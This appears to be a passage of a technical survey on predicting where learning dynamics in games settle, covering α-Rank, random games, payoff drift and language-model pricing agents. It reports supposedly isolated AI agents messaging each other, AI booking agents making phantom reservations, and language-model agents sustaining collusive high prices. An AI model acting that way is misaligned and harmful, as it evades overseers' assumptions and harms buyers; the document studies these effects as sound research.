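A forecaster may ask where play spends its time if small disturbances keep moving it between sinks, rather than where it ends up first. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) answers this question with a method for ranking game-playing programs. The method belongs to the same family as selection by rare mistakes but uses a different model of how a mistake spreads.

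The method assigns a population of m individuals to each player's role. Normally everyone in a population uses the same action. Now and then, one individual switches to a random action, and the others may copy it. A number α, the ranking intensity, controls how strongly payoffs influence copying. If the new action pays Δ more than the old one, it takes over the population with probability

ρ(Δ) = (1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−mαΔ)),

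or 1/m if the two pay the same. Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that these random switches are so rare that each new action takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The state of the system between switches is therefore always a pure profile. Because even harmful actions have a small chance of taking over, every profile can eventually lead to every other, and the long-run share of time at each profile does not depend on the start.

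The following shares are for the four-by-four game with m = 50.

| α | (4,4) | Six-profile cycle | Other nine profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.03 | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

As α grows, play spends nearly all its time at (4,4), because leaving it requires a population to adopt an action with a payoff 4 lower, whereas leaving the cycle requires a loss of only 2, in one or two steps.

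Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. In this example, (4,4) is the highest-ranked single profile from α = 0.01 upward, but its share still rises from 19% to nearly 100%, so a stable ranking doesn't make the shares reliable as probabilities. The shares can also be irrelevant for a very long time. At α = 0.1, play stays in the cycle for about 1.3 million random switches on average before it moves to (4,4). Over a shorter period, the 21% from the random walk is a better guide for a forecaster who considers all pure starting points equally likely.

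Within a single sink, a large α removes the influence of payoff sizes. Omidshafiei and colleagues give a biased version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium probabilities are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. The method gives each action a third of the time when α is very small or very large, and gives Paper the most time at values in between.

The ranking can still be informative. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The last version ranked first with a score of 0.39, and the runner-up scored 0.22. A version from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, above several later ones. The ranking describes how these fixed versions fare against one another, and the copying process behind it is assumed rather than observed.

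Computing the shares takes time proportional to the cube of the number of pure profiles. That is easy for 56 versions in a single population, but two players with a thousand actions each have a million profiles, so the calculation takes on the order of 10¹⁸ steps unless it exploits the many zeros in the transition table.

### How often small sets occur

The four-by-four game has small sets because its payoffs were chosen to produce them. Researchers generate games at random to find out what is typical, much as Robert May did with ecosystems in the 1970s. Real games need not resemble random ones, but comparing the two shows which properties need a special explanation.

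In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) drew the payoffs of two-player games from a Gaussian distribution and varied the correlation between the players' payoffs. A negative correlation makes a game more competitive. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycle of best replies.

They then tested whether such cycles predict what learners do. In 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, they ran six learning rules from 100 starting points each. The rules included fictitious play, the replicator dynamic, reinforcement learning and a rule that tries to anticipate the opponent. For each game, they predicted how often learning would fail to converge with the formula

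C / (C + n),

where C is the number of actions per player that lie on best-reply cycles and n is the number of pure equilibria. In the four-by-four game this is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, which matches the best-reply row in the table of starting points.

Across groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria, the formula explained more than 75% of the variation in non-convergence for every rule. It overestimated non-convergence for fictitious play, which often converges to mixed equilibria. The rules also differed, and some runs failed to converge even in games without best-reply cycles.

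These results show that two-player learning often cycles, but not that it stays within a small closed set. A better reply may lead out of a cycle of best replies, and any closed set containing the cycle may have to be large, as in nearly all the competitive random games that Benisch and colleagues tested.

With many players the picture changes. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study games without ties in which every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best replies can lead from every other profile to every pure equilibrium. Among games with n players and at least one pure equilibrium, the share that is connected is at least

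1 − exp(−cn),

provided that no player has more than δ√(n/log n) actions. Here c and δ are positive constants whose values the theorem does not give, so it does not reveal how many players are enough.

In a connected game, any closed set that contains a profile other than a pure equilibrium also contains every pure equilibrium. The minimal curb sets and the sinks are therefore exactly the pure equilibria. In a game with ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, this prediction leaves 1 of the 1,024 profiles. If there are several equilibria, the graph does little to show which one play will reach, since every other profile can lead to all of them.

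Almost all of these games still have best-reply cycles (the share without one is at most exp(−cn2ⁿ) for some other constant c), but in connected games play can always escape them. Johnston and colleagues conclude that in nearly all games with many players and a pure equilibrium, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one. Under this rule, each player in each round randomly either keeps their action or switches to a best reply. This limits the reach of Hart and Mas-Colell's negative results, which concern all games, but it does not establish how long convergence takes.

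This favourable result depends on two conditions. The first is that a pure equilibrium must exist. If each player has k actions, a given profile is a best reply for all n players with probability 1/kⁿ, and there are kⁿ profiles, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average. In large games the number of pure equilibria is approximately Poisson, so about 37% of these games have none. The second condition is that there must be many players relative to the number of actions each has. If the number of players stays fixed while the number of actions grows, the proportion of games with a pure equilibrium that are connected tends to a limit below one, according to *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), a companion paper by Johnston, Savery, Scott and Tarbush.

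### Experiments with people

Simulated learners follow the rule they are given, so they can't show whether people's play cycles. Laboratory tests have mostly compared the Nash equilibrium with the time average of the learning cycle (economists call this cycle the Shapley polygon). Both are point predictions of average play. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that the economists who proposed the time average considered it the better predictor on both empirical and theoretical grounds.

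Play in the block of the four-by-four game can't show which prediction is right, because its cycle treats actions 1, 2 and 3 alike and both predictions give each of them probability 1/3. Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins designed games in which the predictions differ, and published the results in 2010. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. Each game had a single equilibrium, which put probability 1/2 on Dumb. The equilibrium was stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other, where the time average put no probability on Dumb. They also varied the money at stake, since learning theory predicts more instability when payoffs are higher.

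Subjects in the unstable game with high stakes chose Dumb less often, and played further from equilibrium, than subjects in the other treatments. Learning theory predicts differences in this direction, but the time average wrongly predicted that these subjects would never choose Dumb, and they chose it far more often than that. A curb set would have ruled out no actions in either game, because the only equilibrium uses all four.

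In a later experiment, published in 2014, the same three economists let groups of eight people play three-action games in continuous time, with each person matched against the whole group. When people could change their actions only gradually, the group's mix of actions moved in clear cycles whose direction and size were consistent with standard learning models. When people could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds and simultaneous choices, cycles were weak or absent.

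The time average captured some patterns that the Nash equilibrium missed, but the equilibrium approximated average play fairly well in these games, so neither experiment clearly favours the time average. The evidence for cycles is stronger, but it depends on how people can adjust their actions, which the payoff table does not specify.

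## When payoffs and available actions change

A payoff table can fail to describe the game in four ways. The analyst may have made small errors in measuring the payoffs, or the payoffs may drift over time. The players' past play may change each action's payoff. The table may also leave out an action or a player. A set-valued prediction still holds under some of these failures but is worthless under others.

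### Small errors in payoffs

Suppose every payoff in the table is within δ of its true value. A player's gain from switching actions is the difference between two payoffs, so the table can misstate it by at most 2δ. Let g be the smallest loss, according to the table, that any player would take by unilaterally leaving a closed set. If δ is below g/2, every such departure also lowers the player's true payoff, so the set is closed under the true payoffs too.

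In a finite game, g is positive for every club set, because a player who switches from play in the set to an action outside it always earns strictly less. Every club set therefore remains a club set when payoff errors are small enough. For a curb set, the relevant gap is the smallest payoff advantage of the best inside action over any outside action, across all beliefs about play in the block.

| Set in the four-by-four game | Smallest gap | Survives errors below |
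|---|---|---|
| (4,4), as a strict equilibrium | 4 | 2 |
| Nine-profile block, as a club set | 1 | 1/2 |
| Six-profile cycle, as a sink | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nine-profile block, as a curb set | 2 | 1 |

The block is sturdier as a curb set because only the best inside action, not the worst, has to beat action 4.

Larger errors can change the prediction even when the block stays closed. Suppose Row's true payoff is 0.4 instead of 1 at (1,1), and 0.6 instead of 0 at (3,1). Row then prefers action 3 against Column's action 1, and Column already prefers action 1 against Row's action 3. This makes (3,1) a strict equilibrium inside the block, so the block is no longer minimal and play can settle at (3,1).

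Sets that depend on ties have no such margin. In Basu and Weibull's two-row game, (Top, Left) is a prep set only because Top and Bottom give Row the same payoff against Left. If Bottom's payoff against Left rises slightly, Row does better by switching to Bottom, and (Top, Left) is no longer a prep set.

The set remains closed in every round even if the errors differ from round to round, as long as they stay below the limit. The convergence argument for regularized learning also still holds, because it uses only the payoff lead of actions inside the set over actions outside it. When the opponent plays action 4 with probability q, each of actions 1 to 3 beats action 4 by at least 1 − 5q − 2δ. In continuous time, play therefore approaches the block if both players initially play action 4 with probability below (1 − 2δ)/5. For δ = 1/4 this threshold is 10%, compared with 20% for exact payoffs.

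A related result holds for single points in games with continuous actions. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) shows that, even when players observe only their own realised payoffs, regularized learning converges to strategically robust equilibria, which remain equilibria when payoffs change slightly.

### A drift that breaks closure

We now raise Row's payoff for playing action 4 against Column's actions 1 to 3 from −2 to d − 2, and leave all other payoffs unchanged. In earlier variants of the game, this payoff was −1/2 (d = 1.5) or 0.1 (d = 2.1).

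| Drift | Is the block a club set? | Is the block a curb set? | Is the cycle a sink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 ≤ d < 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| d ≥ 2 | No | No | No |

At d = 1, action 4 pays Row −1 against Column's action 1, the same as action 2, and this tie breaks closure under better replies. The limit is 1 rather than 1/2 because only one of the two payoffs being compared changes with d. At d = 2, action 4 pays 0, which equals Row's payoff at (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1). This adds an arrow from (1,2) to (4,2), where Column gains 4 by moving to (4,4). From d = 2 onward, (4,4) is the graph's only sink.

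Once a set is no longer closed, play can leave it, but a trajectory need not do so immediately. The value of d at which play can leave depends on how the players learn.

| Players | Can leave the block when |
|---|---|
| Replicator dynamic, started close to (2,1) | d > 1 |
| Hurkens's players with enough memory | d ≥ 2 |
| Fictitious play on a settled cycle | d is above about 2.28 |
| Players who take turns replying to the other's latest action | d ≥ 3 |

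Hurkens's players leave at d = 2 because they may believe that Column mixes evenly over actions 1 to 3, which makes action 4 one of Row's best replies. Under fictitious play, the average payoff of Row's leading action never falls below about 0.28 on a settled cycle, so action 4 must have a higher payoff than that for Row to switch to it. Players who reply to the latest action compare action 4 with a best reply whose payoff is 1. Even under the replicator dynamic, the theorem on cyclic sinks implies that play starting close enough to the cycle stays near it until d = 2.

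In a fixed game, replying to the frequencies of past actions is the same as choosing the action with the highest running total of past payoffs. When payoffs change, these two versions of fictitious play can choose different actions. Suppose the players spend 1,000 rounds in the block and d then jumps from 0 to 3. A Row player who knows the new payoffs and applies them to Column's past frequencies switches to action 4 in the next round. Column follows 500 to 750 rounds later, once action 4 makes up between a third and three sevenths of Row's past actions.

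A Row player who adds up past payoffs takes much longer. Action 4 has a running total of −2,000 and now gains 1 per round, so its total stays negative for the next 2,000 rounds. The best total among the other three actions is never negative, so Row doesn't try action 4 during this time.

Reversing the drift does not always reverse its effect. The profile (4,4) is a strict equilibrium for every d. Once action 4 makes up more than three sevenths of both records, play stays at (4,4) even if d returns to 0. A forecaster who knows only the current payoffs would still have to name two minimal sets, although the history already determines which one play will stay in.

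### Theorems about games that change over time

Most theorems on changing games are about tracking an equilibrium as it moves. They typically require the total change to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average change per round tends to zero.

#### Monotone games

Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, study players who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to bid for computing capacity. Each player repeatedly takes a step in the direction that noisy feedback suggests will raise their payoff. Let vᵢ(x) be the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to their own action at profile x. A game is strictly monotone if, for any two different profiles x and x′,

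Σ over players i of ⟨vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x), x′ᵢ − xᵢ⟩ < 0,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. It is strongly monotone if the sum is at most −α‖x′ − x‖² for some α > 0. Roughly, the further the players move in some direction, the less they gain by continuing. Such games have a single equilibrium.

If the changing game settles down to a strictly monotone one and the step sizes suit the rate at which it does so, play converges to the equilibrium of the final game with probability one. For games that never settle but are strongly monotone in every round, Duvocelle and colleagues measure the drift by

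V(T) = Σ ‖x\*ₜ₊₁ − x\*ₜ‖,

the total distance that the equilibrium x\* travels. If V(T) grows like Tʳ with r < 1, suitable steps keep the sum of squared distances between play and the current equilibrium at order T^((2+r)/3). The average squared distance then tends to zero, but the guarantee is slow. With r = 1/2 the bound shrinks like T^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many rounds. Rapidly shrinking steps help when the game settles, but they make it harder to track an equilibrium that keeps moving.

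*Convergence Analysis of the Best Response Algorithm for Time-Varying Games* (2023) gives a similar bound for players who move directly to their best replies. The bound requires α to exceed √(N − 1) times the sensitivity of each player's gradient to the actions of the other N − 1 players, so with ten players α must be more than three times that sensitivity.

These theorems do not cover the four-by-four game or any other finite game in mixed strategies. Row's gradient depends only on Column's strategy, so it stays the same if only Row's strategy changes. The sum above is then zero, but strict monotonicity requires it to be negative.

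#### Zero-sum games and beyond

*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives results for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, where the payoff matrix can change every round, even in response to earlier play. It measures how far the equilibrium moves, the sum of the squared changes in the matrix, and the matrix's total distance from its average.

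These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose one of Row's two actions always pays 0 and the other pays 0.001 in odd rounds and −0.001 in even rounds. The payoffs hardly change, but Row's equilibrium action switches every round. Conversely, multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number that varies from round to round can change them greatly without moving the equilibrium.

The definition of success needs care when payoffs change. In 2019, Cardoso and colleagues compared the players' total payoff with the equilibrium value of the sum of all the rounds' matrices. Zhang and colleagues consider a game of T rounds that is Matching Pennies, with value 0, for the first half and has value 1 per round for the second. Players who follow each round's equilibrium produce a total payoff of T/2, but the summed matrix has value 0, so by the 2019 measure they miss the target by T/2. Zhang and colleagues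 instead compare the total payoff with the sum of the individual rounds' values.

The algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that perform well without moving much. Whatever the opponent does, the player's external regret stays at order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If both players use the algorithm and all three measures grow more slowly than T, the average gain from deviating tends to zero.

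Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, prove a stronger statement about individual rounds. Their players use optimistic gradient descent, which assumes that the next gradient will resemble the last one. Let εₜ be the most that either player could gain by deviating in round t. In a zero-sum game, the sum of εₜ² is at most of order

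1 + (movement of approximate equilibria) + (sum of squared changes in the matrix).

Using approximate equilibria avoids counting jumps like the one above, because both of Row's actions are within 0.001 of the best in every round. The measure also includes a penalty for how inexact the equilibria are. If both measures of change grow more slowly than T, nearly every round is an approximate equilibrium.

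Anagnostides and colleagues also cover potential games, in which a single function gives every player's gain from deviating. For general finite games, they add a mediator that learns which action profiles to recommend while the players learn how best to deviate from its recommendations. If correlated equilibria and payoffs change slowly enough, the recommendations approach the current set of correlated equilibria. The researchers suspect that no comparable result holds without the mediator.

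| Result | Games | What must change slowly | What happens on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvocelle and colleagues | Strongly monotone | The equilibrium | Play gets close to the current equilibrium |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Equilibria and payoffs | Gains from deviating vanish |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Approximate equilibria and payoffs | Gains from deviating vanish |
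| Anagnostides and colleagues | Potential | The potential function | Gains from deviating vanish |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | General finite, with a mediator | Correlated equilibria and payoffs | Gains from disobeying vanish |

*A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) drops monotonicity and derives a regret guarantee for games with more irregular payoffs, provided that the total movement of the players' actions grows more slowly than T. Fictitious play in the nine-profile block meets a condition of this kind because its runs get longer, so switches become rare. Players who take turns choosing best replies don't meet it, since one of them switches every round.

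Play can also have a regular pattern without following an equilibrium. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) describes such a result for a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs vary periodically around a fixed equilibrium. Under a continuous-time gradient rule, play keeps returning close to where it started.

#### Closed sets that change

The mediator result comes closest to tracking a moving set, but correlated equilibria can allow frequent miscoordination in the four-by-four game. None of these theorems tracks a curb set, a club set or a sink. These sets also change differently from equilibria. As d rises, the cycle stays unchanged until d = 2 and then stops being a sink.

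For such sets, the effect of change therefore depends on how often the list of closed sets changes and how long play takes to reach a new one. The total distance moved is a poor measure of change. If the list stays the same for much longer than play takes to reach a new set, the fixed-game theorem can describe each period between changes separately, provided that play begins the period close enough to one of the sets.

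### Payoffs that depend on past play

Suppose each round in the nine-profile block raises d by 0.01, up to a maximum of 2.5. Starting from d = 0, play can follow the six-profile cycle for 200 rounds, at which point d reaches 2 and the cycle is no longer a sink. Play inside the predicted set has then made the prediction invalid, an effect that cannot be seen from any single round's payoff table.

The usual remedy is to add a state to the model. In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the state determines the current payoffs and, together with the players' actions, the probabilities of the next state. If the rule for moving between states is fixed, the larger game is fixed too, and the definitions of closed sets apply to it.

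The state in the example is d, which has 251 possible values. If the players consider only current payoffs, we can draw arrows between pairs consisting of a profile and a value of d, which gives a graph with 16 × 251 = 4,016 nodes. In every sink, the players are at (4,4), so the forecast no longer includes the cycle.

The problem becomes much larger when players care about future payoffs, because each player then chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every state. With four actions and 251 states, each player has 4²⁵¹, or about 10¹⁵¹, pure policies, even if policies depend only on the current state. This makes any method that lists all profiles impractical.

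Available guarantees may also be weaker. The convergence result in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) is for coarse correlated equilibria, which can consist entirely of dominated actions even in games without a state. In *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025), the state responds to both the players and arbitrary outside disturbances, and the costs also change. The paper treats convergence to a fixed Nash equilibrium as generally irrelevant in this setting and instead bounds each player's regret. When the players share a common interest, it also bounds the distance from equilibrium in each round.

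#### Deployment as a cause of change

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that deploying an AI system makes its environment non-stationary. Developers usually train and test a system against data, reward models and benchmarks that do not respond to it. After deployment, people change their habits, organisations revise their rules and other AI systems retrain. The paper calls this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that the system's own policy changes its rewards or how its environment evolves.

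They add that exploiting a regularity gives others a reason to remove it, so more aggressive exploitation makes the regularity disappear sooner. In one of their scenarios, AI booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms raise prices, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

For set-valued predictions, it matters which of these responses the model already includes. If the restaurants are players and overbooking is one of their actions, their response is ordinary play in a fixed Markov game, and a closed set can account for it. If a regulator outside the model bans phantom bookings, the payoffs change. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a powerful new optimizer can also change which strategies are available. They argue from definitions, scenarios and examples from other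 research, so they show ways a fixed model can fail, but not how quickly a particular deployment would make it fail.

#### Predicting play under new payoffs

Sometimes a designer knows the new payoffs in advance and wants to predict how agents will respond, as when a video platform plans to reward different kinds of content. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use play under the old payoffs to learn how a population responds to incentives, then apply the learned response to the new payoffs (*Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*).

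Let x list the share of the population using each action and u(x) the actions' payoffs. In their model, the population moves in the direction z that maximises

u(x) · z − ½ z · G(x)z,

where the entries of z sum to zero. The first term is the gain from moving towards better-paid actions, and the second is the cost of moving. A neural network estimates the response that the cost matrix G(x) implies. Different choices of G(x) yield the replicator and projection dynamics.

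The central assumption is that the response to incentives stays the same when the payoffs change. In the platform example, creators would find it as hard to switch categories under the new rewards as under the old ones. Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, the error in predicting one step of length h is at most B(1 + γ)h². The constant B depends on the size and smoothness of the payoffs and the response, and γ is larger when the old payoffs give less information about the new incentives. The theorem also requires each action's share of the population to stay above some positive minimum.

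One test used rock-paper-scissors and a version that swaps the winner and loser of every matchup. A model that had seen one game predicted play in the other under the replicator dynamic. Its average error at the end of a trajectory was 0.023, compared with 0.204 for the best alternative method. The simulation was designed to keep the response rule the same.

A second test used 122 days of trending YouTube videos from ten countries and 15 categories. The method had the lowest errors for countries left out of training. But the researchers had to infer payoffs from user engagement, and they compared countries instead of observing a platform before and after it changed its rewards. The test therefore only indirectly supports the assumption that responses stay the same under a new reward rule.

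The theorem also gives little information about which closed set play will reach. It does not apply to trajectories on which an action dies out, as actions 1 to 3 do near (4,4). It bounds the error of only a single step, and near the border between two basins a small error can send the predicted trajectory to the wrong set. If the players also change how they learn, the central assumption fails.

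### Missing actions and players

A proof that a set is closed covers only the actions in the model. Suppose Row has a fifth action that pays 1/2 against each of Column's actions 1 to 3. All sixteen entries in the original table are still correct, but the block is not closed under best replies, because the new action pays 1/2 against an even mixture and the others pay 0. The cycle is no longer a sink either, because Row gains by leaving (1,2). The tolerance for small errors does not help, because it applies only to payoffs in the table.

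The profile (4,4) remains a strict equilibrium if the fifth action pays less than 2 against Column's action 4. More generally, a forecaster who discovers a new action can check whether a closed set remains closed by looking only at the action's payoffs against play inside that set. However, the forecaster cannot check actions they have not thought of.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages with one another. A model that assumed the agents couldn't communicate would have left messaging out of their available actions.

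Missing players raise a similar problem, but it matters who is unaware of them, because learners may not need to know that they have opponents. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games with linear state dynamics and quadratic costs, in which players are unaware of one another and update their strategies at ever longer intervals. Play still converges to equilibrium, at a rate that depends on how stable the equilibrium is. If the intervals double each time and every update removes a tenth of the remaining error, the error shrinks with elapsed time t like t^(−0.15), so reducing it tenfold requires t to grow by a factor of almost four million.

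A forecaster who overlooks a player may be analysing the wrong game. Duvocelle and colleagues allow players to come and go by listing everyone who ever takes part and setting a player's payoff to zero in rounds they miss. The list must be complete, and the zero payoffs conflict with strong monotonicity because an absent player's payoff does not depend on their own action. The tracking theorem therefore doesn't apply to such rounds without further argument.

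An outsider, meaning a player left out of the model, is less of a problem if its influence is limited. Its choices change the modelled players' payoffs. In the four-by-four game, if it can shift each payoff only by less than 1/2, the block and the cycle stay closed whatever the outsider does.

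## When the learning rule changes: language-model agents in use

A set-valued forecast can fail even when payoffs stay fixed, because an agent may not learn as the theorem assumes. This is a practical concern for agents built on large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece. An operator gives the model a prompt, which may contain instructions, the rules of the game and a record of past play, and the model's output determines the next action. The context window limits how much text the model can use at once.

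| What most of the theorems assume | What deployed language-model agents do |
|---|---|
| One update rule for as long as the agent plays | Adapt to the text in the context window, and change when the operator edits the prompt or installs a new model version |
| A response to payoffs or to the record of play alone | Also respond to wording, to the format of the record and to notes they wrote earlier |
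| No model of how the others learn | Can reason about how a rival will react to a move |
| A separate learner for each player | May share one model with many other players |

If the operator changes nothing, a language-model agent formally still has a stationary learning rule, because the same model and settings produce the same probabilities from the same history. Bichler and colleagues therefore treat deployment as part of the learning rule. They define a deployment by the form of the history, the available actions, the form of the answer, the time between decisions, the notes that carry over, and the prompt with its settings. Changing any of these can change the rule even if the model stays the same.

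Nobody knows the form of the learning rule that a language-model agent follows in use, so a forecaster can't tell whether curb sets, club sets or neither will suit it. A model that samples its answers at random may also give every action some small probability. Then no set smaller than the whole game is strictly closed, and the forecast depends on how rarely the agent leaves the predicted set.

### Standard learners in a price war

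Bichler and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in a market like the earlier one with a price grid. Two firms, each with a cost of 0.10 per unit, choose among 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36. The firm with the lower price again serves all demand, here 1,000 units per period, and the firms share it if their prices are equal.

If both firms charge k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k per period, while undercutting by one step would earn 13(k − 1). Undercutting earns more whenever k is above 2, so a shared price is an equilibrium only at 0.100, 0.113 or 0.126, and only the equilibrium at 0.113 is strict. Best replies can lead there from every other pair of prices, so this one pair out of 441 is the game's only minimal curb set and its only sink. By the theorem on price grids, play is also close to cost when both firms have no swap regret.

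The researchers paired seven standard learners with one another and with themselves, and ran each of the 28 pairings ten times for ten million periods:

- Exp3, BM-RM and UCB learn only from their own profits. Exp3 keeps external regret low and BM-RM keeps swap regret low, while UCB picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit.
- PPO is a reinforcement learner that adjusts its behaviour towards a higher total reward.
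- Regularized learning with a Euclidean penalty, regret matching and a fictitious play that favours recent rounds also use the rival's price.

Twenty of the 21 pairings without UCB ended near competitive prices, as did five of the seven with UCB. When UCB played itself, the average price stayed near 0.34, probably because UCB makes no random choices except perhaps in ties. Two copies that start with the same price would then keep matching each other and always split the market, so higher prices would earn them more. The other two exceptions were PPO against UCB, at about 0.17, and PPO against fictitious play, at about 0.22.

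Convergence was often slow. Pairs in which both learners used the rival's price settled within 10,000 periods, but pairs in which neither used it took a median of about 600,000.

### Language models in the same market

The language-model experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer first released in 2024. According to Bichler and colleagues, the paper's agents kept prices above the competitive level in markets where the firms' products differ. Each agent saw the raw record of recent periods, including the rival's prices, and set one price each period.

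Bichler and colleagues rebuilt this set-up, here called the point-price agent, and compared it with a distribution agent. The distribution agent receives a summary of how each price has performed and assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices. Software then draws prices from these probabilities, usually for 25 or 50 periods before the model updates them. Both agents write notes to themselves. Most runs used Gemini 3 Flash.

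| Market | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two point-price agents | 5 of 300 periods | High prices; buyers keep 15% of the surplus |
| Two distribution agents | 10 of 2,000 periods | Near-competitive prices; buyers keep 95% |
| Distribution agent against Exp3, BM-RM, PPO or UCB | 10 of 2,000 periods each | The agent undercuts and takes 71–72% of the profit |
| Point-price agent against a distribution agent that sees its price | 1 of 300 periods | Both settle near the 0.36 ceiling |
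| Point-price agent against a distribution agent that does not | 1 of 300 periods | Recurring cycles, with an average price of 0.26 |

The distribution agents in the last two rows updated every period.

The researchers changed one component of the deployment at a time, in a market with differentiated products, to find out which mattered. Asking the agents for a distribution instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. The full change to a distribution agent that updated every 50 periods reduced the excess to 13% of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices. Each variant had five runs, and some results varied widely between runs, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

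Hiding the rival's price doesn't always protect buyers. In the mixed market, the point-price agent kept its price near the ceiling for long periods, and the distribution agent learned from its own sales that high prices below that level were profitable. The point-price agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. When the distribution agent could see its rival's price, the point-price agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods, even though the distribution agent undercut it by one step in a third of them and earned 66% of the profit.

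No closed set of the one-round game explains this restraint. At the ceiling each firm earns 130, and a firm that undercut by one step would earn 247 in that period. Point-price agents often wrote that an undercut would lead the rival to lower its future prices. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but how often they discussed the rival varied with the information the agent received. The share was 96–99% when agents saw raw histories and the rival's prices, and 3–6% when they saw summarised histories and the rival's prices were hidden.

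Prices also depended on the opponent. One simple rule raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. The point-price agent matched this rule's price from the third period on, and both reached the ceiling by period 21. Coin betting, a learner that uses the rival's price, undercut the point-price agent until the agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Adding firms did not reliably lower prices. In single runs, the prices of three point-price agents cycled around an average of 0.26, while four agents stayed at the ceiling from period 74 onward.

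These results show that high prices are possible, but not how common they would be among deployed agents. The evidence on mixed markets comes from one model and one run per market, apart from a few runs with GPT-5.6 Terra in which prices also stayed high. No language-model run lasted more than 2,000 periods, far fewer than many standard learners needed to settle, so some high prices might have collapsed later. But a firm that sets one price a day would need almost ten months to go through even 300 periods.

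### The case for convergence

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning agents can reach equilibrium-like play without further training. The argument concerns repeated games in which players care about future payoffs. It assumes that an agent chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps a finite menu of strategies that the opponent might be following, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
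2. It draws one strategy from the menu according to these probabilities.
3. It plays the best continuation against that strategy.

Replying to a single strategy drawn from the belief is less accurate than replying to the whole belief, but the loss shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the strategies on the menu have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss is at most 1 − Σ pₖ². With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the bound is 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02.

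Under Kang's assumptions, play eventually comes close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from that point on. Kang argues that this can happen even while every opponent is still learning, because an opponent who learns still follows a single strategy, a function from histories to actions, and the others can learn to predict that function on the path that play takes.

The assumptions are demanding. Each menu must contain the opponent's true strategy, and the agent's experience must eventually distinguish that strategy from every alternative that would change the agent's choice. Every player's initial beliefs, update rule and decision rule must also stay fixed from the start. Installing a new model version breaks this last condition, unless the menu already includes a strategy that switches at the right time.

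Kang also excludes certain games, including rock-paper-scissors. To be included, a game must have at least one player who, by committing to some action, can get at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to. The four-by-four game meets this condition because a player who commits to action 4 gets 2, while the opponent can hold a player down to −2/3 by playing the mixed equilibrium that uses all four actions.

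This result is consistent with the high prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. Suppose both firms charge the ceiling price of 0.36, and each threatens to charge 0.10 forever if the other undercuts. Undercutting earns 247 once and nothing afterwards, while continuing earns 130 per period. If a firm values each period at λ times the one before, undercutting doesn't pay when (1 − λ) · 247 ≤ 130, which means λ is at least about 0.47. These strategies are then an equilibrium of the repeated game. Convergence to a repeated-game equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee low prices, although Bichler and colleagues did not establish that their agents' strategies formed such an equilibrium.

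Kang proves a separate result for agents who only predict the opponent's next action and reply to it. If all of them always make a single definite prediction and, from some point on, always predict correctly, play reaches an equilibrium of the one-round game. The second condition is demanding, and it fails in the nine-profile block when players predict only actions 1 to 3. They then play only these actions, and because the block has no pure equilibrium, at least one player must keep making mistakes.

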